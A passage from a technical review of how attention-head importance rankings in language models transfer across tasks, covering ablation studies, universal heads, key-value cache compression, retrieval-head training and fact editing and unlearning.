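The first term measures how badly the estimated effects predict the accuracies, where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The second term penalizes the total size of the effects, which makes most of them exactly zero. If accuracy is low in both runs without a head, but normal in other runs without the 40 or so heads that were off alongside it, the regression attributes the drop to that head.

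In theory, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of runs roughly proportional to $k \log(N/k)$, which grows much more slowly than $N$. But each head is off in only two runs, which is very little evidence. If the groups were otherwise random, about one head in five would be off in exactly the same two runs as some other head, and no regression could separate their effects. This helps explain why repeated searches agreed on the top one or two heads but not on the rest. Because most estimated effects are zero, the method produces a short list of important heads rather than a full ranking.

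Removing the top five heads on each list changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points. The general score averages four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

| Model | Mathematics heads: GSM8K | Mathematics heads: general | Coding heads: MBPP | Coding heads: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
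| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |

The mathematics results are strong evidence that a few heads can matter much more to one ability than to others. Removing the GSM8K heads from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its score by 60.2 points on the Arithmetic test, which, like the general benchmarks, compares the probabilities of given options. The effect is therefore not limited to tests like GSM8K that require the model to write out an answer. Earlier work had independently found the two strongest mathematics heads. When the model reads a sum, one tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second.

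The coding results are less clear. Removing the coding heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered HellaSwag from 80.4% to 71.3%, a loss that the general average partly hides. The coding results also lack a test like Arithmetic that would separate the ability to code from the ability to write a long answer.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities in fewer heads, but their figures don't support this well once the models' different starting scores are taken into account. Without the five mathematics heads, Llama-3.1-8B lost 52% of its GSM8K score, Llama-3.2-3B lost 62% and Llama-3.2-1B lost 69%, so the relative loss was largest in the smallest model. This may be partly because five heads are a larger share of a small model.

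In the one-at-a-time search of Llama-3.1-8B, the top-five lists for GSM8K, coding, swearing and rhyming had no heads in common, while those for GSM8K and Arithmetic overlapped. This fits the idea that different abilities depend on different heads, but only the first one or two places on each list are reliable, and two unrelated lists of five would almost never share a head anyway.

### Universal heads

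Those lists leave out the heads that do the most damage. In five of the six models, the searches kept returning a few heads that affected many unrelated tasks, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They removed these heads from the lists and studied them separately. In Llama-3.1-8B there are three, all in the first two layers (layers 0 and 1). Removing each one changed accuracy as follows:

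| Head removed | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval (coding) | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.5 | 58.4 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Layer 0, head 31 | −9.1 | −25.6 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −77.3 | −58.4 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −77.2 | −13.6 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Removing head 29 in layer 1 lowered the model's score by 81 points in mathematics on average and by 38 on the general benchmarks. The errors also differed in kind from those caused by removing mathematics heads. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it answered every question with a function that tests whether a number is prime.

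Even these "universal" heads matter more for some tasks than for others. Removing head 31 in layer 1 ruined performance on mathematics but barely changed it on MMLU, and removing any of the three had little effect on rhyming.

It is also unclear whether universal heads carry information, since Bair and colleagues found them by zero ablation, which also removes constant vectors. Head 31 in layer 0 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the beginning of the text. That marker is always the same, and no earlier layer has changed it, so the head must write almost the same vector on every prompt. The head might therefore score close to zero under mean ablation. The paper doesn't test this, because it compares zero and mean ablation only for the mathematics heads.

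Filtering out universal heads makes sense in a search for task-specific heads, but it can make transfer look weaker. If the two universal heads in layer 1 had stayed in the GSM8K list, they would have ranked first and second, and removing GSM8K's top five would have ruined coding as well. The experiment would then have looked like evidence of strong transfer from mathematics to coding.

Some heads seem to be specific to a question format. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing head 14 in layer 0 cut the MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, about the same as guessing, but lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.3 points and did not lower the ARC-Challenge score. It also ruined performance on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This is probably because MMLU and WMDP usually ask for the letter of an answer, while the usual version of ARC-Challenge compares the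 probabilities of the full answers. If so, this head helps the model choose a letter, as the gather and aggregate heads do. Rankings for two tests of knowledge could therefore agree because both tests use letters.

### Six tasks with much the same components

Li and Subramani reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bair and colleagues. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the task with Mary and John, a question about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). For each task, they removed its own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the damage. The specificity gap for task $B$ is

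$$D_{B \to B} - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{A \neq B} D_{A \to B}$$

with $D_{A \to B}$ as before, but for circuits instead of top-ranked heads. A gap near zero means that another task's circuit matters to $B$ as much as its own does.

They ran the test with two kinds of circuit, one made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward networks) and the other of single neurons inside the feed-forward networks. They also measured consistency, the share of the circuit found on a single example that belongs to the circuit for the whole task.

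| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward networks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward networks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Sets of neurons were specific, unlike whole components, but they lacked the components' consistency, as few of the same neurons came up from one example to the next. The pattern was the same under mean ablation, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tried features learned by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's internal state into simpler parts. The features behaved much like neurons.

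### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. In one, removing five mathematics heads lowered the model's performance by 40.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 points on the general benchmarks. In the other, the average specificity gap for the model's component circuits was only 0.2 points with integrated gradients and 1.1 points with relevance patching.

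Feed-forward networks are probably the main reason. Bair and colleagues removed only heads. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a typical circuit that Li and Subramani found for a single example contained about 50 heads and between 17 and 28 of the model's 28 feed-forward networks. Removing that many networks would probably ruin performance on any task, regardless of which task was used to select them. The Gemma models' circuits are nearly all feed-forward networks, and in at least one case two different tasks had identical circuits.

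The heads in these circuits varied much more between tasks than the feed-forward networks did. Each task's circuit in the base Llama-3.2-3B contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads were in all six circuits, compared with 14 feed-forward networks. One of the three mostly attends to the beginning of the text. Another attends to whatever the task depends on, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence. The evidence for a lack of specificity is therefore much stronger for feed-forward networks than for heads.

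The size of the set also matters, because a larger set is more likely to include something that another task needs. Five heads are less than 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B, while the component circuits started from the top 10% of all components. When Li and Subramani raised the cut-off for neurons from the top 10% to the top 30%, the specificity gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points with integrated gradients and from 26.8 to 14.8 with relevance patching. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, although it had few components and most of them were feed-forward networks.

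With relevance patching, the low gap may also mean that the circuits were not very important. Removing them reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random components did, by an average of 11% of the model's original accuracy. This control is also imperfect, because the addition circuit found in Llama-3.2-3B with integrated gradients contained all 28 feed-forward networks, which left none for a matching random set.

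The studies also differ in whether they filtered out universal heads. Bair and colleagues removed them by hand, and Li and Subramani did not, yet the universal heads did not turn up in all six circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three universal heads are in layers 0 and 1, while the three shared heads are in layers 4, 9 and 15. The scoring method explains this better than the fact that one study used the instruction-tuned model and the other the base model, since fine-tuning doesn't renumber heads. Li and Subramani's scores depend on how a component's output differs between the original and altered prompts. A head that writes the same vector on both therefore scores zero, however much the model depends on that vector, whereas zero ablation gives it a high score.

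The tasks differed as well. Mathematics has little in common with choosing a plausible continuation or answering yes-or-no questions. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks ask for the letter of an answer, and two of those come from the same benchmark, so their circuits should overlap. Boolean logic has only two possible answers, and the models got between 57% and 88% right, which leaves little accuracy to lose. But task similarity can't fully explain the overlap, since even the circuits for addition and the science questions overlapped heavily.

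The studies partly agree about arithmetic. Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks share from those that only one of them uses. On most tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage. Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. Mathematics may be easier than most abilities to separate from the rest, in which case its results aren't typical.

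A direct test would rank only the heads in one model, then remove five or fifty of them for each task, with and without the universal heads. The results would show how much of the disagreement comes from size and how much from feed-forward networks.

### When two tasks share a procedure

Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies took shared components as evidence of a shared procedure without checking whether every task needs those components. The best-known example is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares the Mary and John task, where the model has to pick the name that occurs only once, with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one item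 from a list in the prompt and copy it, although the sentences look quite different.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find the heads involved. They replaced one head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, and let the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the final prediction. They first found the heads that affected the prediction directly, then worked backwards to find the earlier heads that affected those.

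In GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, the circuits for the name task and the colour task included 32 different heads between them, and 25 of these (78%) were in both circuits. Random circuits of the same size would share about two heads. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and late heads called mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, the name task uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses other heads to pass on which object the question is about.

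Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, and its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one other head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Correcting the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the name task had suggested. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than overlap alone, because heads that were merely needed for any output wouldn't be expected to respond this way. It doesn't show that the model normally solves the colour task like this, since the researchers had to direct the heads to the wrong colours themselves.

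The overlap was much lower with tasks that require something else. A task of naming a later year shared 22% of its components with the colour task and 17% with the name task. Naming capitals shared 25% with both, mostly mover heads, which makes sense because the model still has to move the answer to the end of the prompt.

In larger models, the same two tasks had fewer top heads in common. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the prediction in each task, and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. These counts can't be compared directly with the 78%, which covers the whole circuit. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for the name task behaved the same way on the colour task, though none was in that task's top ten. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and use different ones for different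 tasks. Top-k overlap can therefore be low even when two tasks share a procedure, just as universal heads can make unrelated tasks look alike.

### Language and arithmetic

Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks to separate the ability a task requires from how the prompt looks. The model might have to solve "2 * 1 + 3", solve the same sum written in words, or spell the sum out without solving it. Three other tasks tested language: choosing between "is" and "are", choosing between "he" and "she", and naming a category.

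In Qwen3-8B, the circuits depended more on the ability a task required than on the symbols it used. The circuit for sums written in numerals had a faithfulness of 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 of the circuit for sums in words. On the three language tasks, it scored between −0.01 and 0.07, while those tasks' own circuits scored between 0.94 and 1.13.

The separation was weaker in the other direction. The three language circuits scored 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in numerals, which is 38 to 48% of the 0.60 scored by the circuit made for those sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language circuits recovered 29 to 59% as much as the sums circuit. This overlap may arise because the language circuits include parts that the model needs for any answer, or because faithfulness gives partial credit for moving towards the right answer.

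The researchers also looked for a procedure shared by language and arithmetic. In one task, the model had to identify which part of a sum to calculate first, and in another, the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. Both require the model to work out how the parts of an expression fit together. In Qwen3-8B, the sum-parsing circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit itself. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on sums, compared with 0.57 for the sum-parsing circuit. Similar descriptions of two tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model solves them in the same way.

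These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's, even though both studies used integrated gradients. Suppose addition and grammar share a core and each also need parts of their own. Removing the addition circuit would remove the core, so grammar would fail. Keeping only the addition circuit would preserve the core but remove the parts specific to grammar, so grammar would still fail. The same model would therefore appear to show transfer in the first test and separation in the second. The studies also selected different units. Kisako and colleagues selected connections between components, and two tasks can use the same feed-forward network but pass its output to different places.

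Neither study isolates attention heads. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) isolated them in *K-MSHC*, using Gemma-9B and tasks that require telling correct sentences, sums and word problems from incorrect ones. They removed groups of heads and tested how well a simple classifier could still separate right from wrong using the model's final internal state. Grammar and arithmetic shared many weakly contributing heads, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of their strong heads. The most important heads for each task rarely mattered much for the others. Two tasks like grammar and arithmetic could therefore have a moderate rank correlation but little top-k overlap. The evidence is limited to one model, and a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer.

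## Can a ranking serve as a general map of the model?

A ranking from one task can help a developer decide which heads to compress, but it is a poor map of what matters in the model as a whole. The case for using it as a map has four premises:

1. A high importance score shows that the head contributes to the task.
2. The head contributes by performing a definite function, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.
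3. The head performs the same function on other tasks.
4. Other tasks need that function to a similar degree.

If all four are true, the heads that rank highest on one task are the ones that matter most in general.

### Where the argument is weak

Ablation gives good evidence that a head contributes to a task. For example, removing one particular head from Llama-3.1-8B did far more damage on GSM8K than removing five random ones. The main objection is that the damage may come from whatever replaces the head's output, rather than from the loss of the head itself. In GPT-2 small, the replacement caused most of the damage for the median component under zero ablation. Self-repair causes the opposite error by hiding heads that do contribute.

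The best evidence that heads have definite functions comes from Merullo and colleagues, who almost doubled GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on colour questions by redirecting the attention of a few heads. But some universal heads may only supply a constant vector that later layers depend on. Li and Subramani also point to earlier evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks can use the same head for different functions.

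Heads sometimes keep their function on other tasks. Heads that Zhang and colleagues chose for finding passages in long chat histories were almost as good at web search as heads chosen on web-search questions. In other cases, whether a head keeps its function depends on how broadly one describes that function. The head that favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital favours "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Its function is the same if described as naming the type of answer, but not if described as promoting the word "cities". The third premise is therefore almost impossible to refute if the description is broad enough.

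The fourth premise is the weakest. Its best support is that written reasoning involves many small lookups, so solving math problems depends on some of the same heads as retrieval. But how much a model depends on a function can change with the answer format, even when the questions stay the same. Removing lookup heads from Llama-3.1-8B hurt its performance on school science questions far more when it wrote its answer than when the test only compared the probabilities of the options.

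Heads can keep their functions on every task and still change places in the ranking. Suppose that head $h$ performs a share $c_{hf}$ of function $f$, and that task $T$ loses $n_{fT}$ points if the model can't perform that function. If the effects add up, the head's importance score is

$$I_h(T) = \sum_f c_{hf}\, n_{fT}$$

A head's rank can change between tasks even when the head does the same thing in both. Suppose one head does all the lookup and another does all the arithmetic. Removing the lookup head lowers the score by 30 points on questions about a document and by 5 on plain sums, while removing the arithmetic head lowers them by 5 and 30. The lookup head therefore ranks first on the document questions and second on the sums. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 XL, where several top heads for the Mary and John task behaved the same way on the colour task but did not rank in its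 top ten.

### Saving memory by head

Developers already use rankings beyond the task they came from when they compress a model's memory. A head attends to each earlier token using two vectors, a key that it compares with the current token and a value that it adds to a weighted average. The model stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In Llama-3-8B, each of the 32 layers has 8 groups of heads, and each group stores one key and one value per token, each with 128 numbers at two bytes per number. This takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 131 gigabytes for a million tokens, which is more than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor can hold.

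*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full cache only for the heads that seem to need it. The other heads keep just the first few tokens and the most recent ones. To choose the heads, the researchers hide ten random 32-word passkeys in a long text and have the model repeat them. They tune a gate on each head to keep the model's final internal state as close as possible to the original while giving as few heads as possible the full cache. The score measures how much the output changes when a head loses access to distant tokens, so it differs from both an attention score and an ordinary ablation score.

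With half the cache, Llama-3-70B scored 79.4% on MMLU, the same as with the full cache, and 47.1% on the programming test MBPP, down from 47.9%. The MBPP result is more informative because MMLU hardly tests the use of distant tokens. When every head kept only the first and most recent tokens, with the same total memory, the MBPP score fell to 5.6% but the MMLU score fell only to 77.5%. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the heads they chose with a random selection on these tests.

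The losses are larger in models that reason at length. Du and colleagues found that DuoAttention held up fairly well on ordinary chat models but much less well on reasoning versions, even where the two versions had nearly the same MBPP score before compression. They attribute this mainly to the longer answers. If they are right, the heads may be doing the same job in both models, but a long answer needs it more. DuoAttention with 40% of the head groups compressed had cost the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B no more than about 2 points on four tests, but it did worse on a mathematics competition (AIME) and on hard exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

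| Test | Nothing compressed | Retrieval heads kept, 40% compressed | Retrieval heads kept, 60% compressed | Reasoning heads kept, 60% compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Chemistry | 45.8 | 36.4 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| Computer science | 51.5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 43.2 |
| Law | 26.4 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 20.6 |
| Physics | 44.0 | 38.6 | 29.4 | 37.4 |

Du and colleagues chose the reasoning heads on mathematics problems, yet keeping them also preserved more of the model's performance on law. The heads may therefore matter because all these tests call for long written answers, whatever the subject. Small differences in the table mean little because AIME has only 30 problems and the paper elsewhere gives a different chemistry score for the uncompressed model, 40.2%.

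Giving each head memory in proportion to its score makes mistakes in the ranking less costly. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, start from an average allowance of $b$ tokens per head, take a fraction $1/\beta$ of every head's allowance to form a shared pool $B$, and divide the pool by importance score $S_h$:

$$b_h = \left(b - \frac{b}{\beta}\right) + S_h B$$

They first used Wu and colleagues' copying score from the needle test. They then tried a score that counts attention to any part of the answer, and finally added needles that require a reasoning step. In one of these, the model has to work out which of two people is younger before it can find that person's favourite thing. The table gives average scores on six sets of questions about documents. In every row except the first, each head kept 128 tokens on average, about 1.5% of the input.

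| How the memory was divided | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory for every head | 32.9 | 33.0 |
| Equally | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| By copying score, ordinary needles | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| By the new score, ordinary needles | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| By the new score, reasoning needles | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The ranking from the plain needle test transferred well to real documents, recovering more than half of what equal division had lost. Adding reasoning to the needles raised the score by another 1.0 points in Llama and 0.4 in Mistral. Gains this small are uncertain because Fu and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and reported the best result.

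### Training through the retrieval heads

If retrieval heads matter for many tasks, strengthening them might improve them all. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried this with RetMask. They ranked heads by Wu and colleagues' attention score and zeroed the top 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. The masked model made errors such as shortening a company's name from "Chengdu Push Biotechnology" to "Chengdu". They then had the intact and masked models answer about 294,000 chat prompts, and trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to the masked model's.

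The training prompts averaged 64 tokens, but the trained model did better on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the results when the rejected answers came from a model with 40 random non-retrieval heads masked.

| Long-context task | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Citing sources | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
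| Questions about long documents | 42.7 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.8 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Synthetic recall | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| Summarising | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 |

The gains in re-ranking and citation seem to come from the retrieval heads, since masking other heads produced little or no improvement. Both gains also appeared with prompts from a second chat dataset. The gain in summarising was slightly larger when the researchers masked other heads, so it probably has little to do with retrieval. Learning from many examples improved by 1.1 points, only 0.6 more than in the control, and got slightly worse in Qwen3-8B.

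The effect on Qwen3-8B was also smaller overall. Its average rose from 44.7 to 45.6, and masking non-retrieval heads raised it almost as much, to 45.5. Ma and Okazaki observe that the method worked best in models where a few heads do most of the retrieval, perhaps because in other models the remaining heads make up for the masked ones. They tested only four models and trained each version once, so the pattern is tentative.

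The mathematics results show why damage from ablation is a poor guide to what training can improve. Masking more than 60 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on MATH-500 to below 10%, but training with RetMask barely changed the score, from 53% to 52%. The model needs those heads for mathematics, but something else seems to limit its performance. Llama's coding and general knowledge scores also stayed within about 3 points of their original values. Its score on GPQA, a hard science test, rose from 25% to 33%, but Ma and Okazaki do not credit the retrieval heads for this, because preference training can have general effects.

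### Finding a fact and changing it

A map could also help developers correct a fact a model has learned, or make the model forget it. The obvious place to edit is where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The study looked at feed-forward layers, not attention heads, but the same reasoning applies to a map of heads.

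Hase and colleagues located facts by causal tracing. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Tracing then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better in the layers where restoring the outputs had recovered more of the probability.

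The tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason is that the edits nearly always worked, with an average success of over 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where success varied more. It explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of them.

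Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where information is while the model runs, but an edit elsewhere may be able to override it. They caution that they tested only short English statements of fact and fairly small models.

Later work suggests that location can help guide edits if researchers first identify what each part of the model does. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that choosing what to edit by tracing effects on the output often works no better than updating the whole model. They instead separated the layers that look up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found the lookup layers by training classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal state. Edits to those layers held up better both when they changed the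 question to multiple choice and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the rest. They suggest that editing the later parts leaves the fact in the model, where another kind of prompt can still retrieve it.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing two methods of locating it shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. The researchers trained models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods seemed to remove the details but targeted the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method worked much better when the researchers gave it the right weights. An accurate location can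 therefore be useful, but ordinary training may not store facts so separately.

Editing is also riskier when different abilities share the same parts of the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on models that differed in how much structure their knowledge shared. The methods were better at removing some knowledge while keeping the rest when less structure was shared. Importance scores from a single task can't reveal this risk because they don't show which other tasks use the same heads.

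### Alternatives to a single ranking

Averaging scores over many tasks reduces noise and favours heads that matter on many of them. In OPT-66B, an averaged ranking worked about as well as the task's own ranking on one new task and less well on another. But averaging can hide specialised heads. A head worth 28 points on one task and nothing on 13 others averages 2 points, which ranks it below a head worth 3 points on every task.

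The computation needed to rank heads depends on how researchers score them. Ablating each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately on 14 tasks takes 14,336 evaluations. Ma and Okazaki needed at most 2 GPU-hours to rank a model's heads by attention, while Du and colleagues needed 22 to 40 GPU-hours to rank them by reinforcement learning. At those rates, 14 rankings would take up to 28 GPU-hours by attention and 308 to 560 by reinforcement learning.

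A profile keeps a head's score on each task separate, so it can distinguish specialised heads from universal ones. It takes the same number of evaluations as an average, but each score has to be reliable individually. If the errors are independent, averaging 14 scores makes the standard error about 3.7 times smaller, and making each score that precise would take 14 times as many test prompts. With 14,336 scores, a 5% significance test would flag about 700 even if no head mattered to any task. A profile also doesn't show which heads can replace each other, and it is useful for a new task only if researchers know which tested tasks the new one resembles.

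Units smaller than heads can separate tasks better, but there are far more of them. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 heads and feed-forward networks combined, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons inside those networks. Ablating each neuron individually would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually use gradients to estimate the effect. Neurons were much more specific to tasks than heads and feed-forward networks were, but less than 2% of the important neurons on a typical example were also important on at least three quarters of the task's other examples. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, but they require a trained autoencoder for each model.

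These neurons are not parts of attention heads, so a map based on them can miss what the heads do. On the Mary and John task, removing the important neurons left accuracy unchanged, while removing the important heads and feed-forward networks lowered it.
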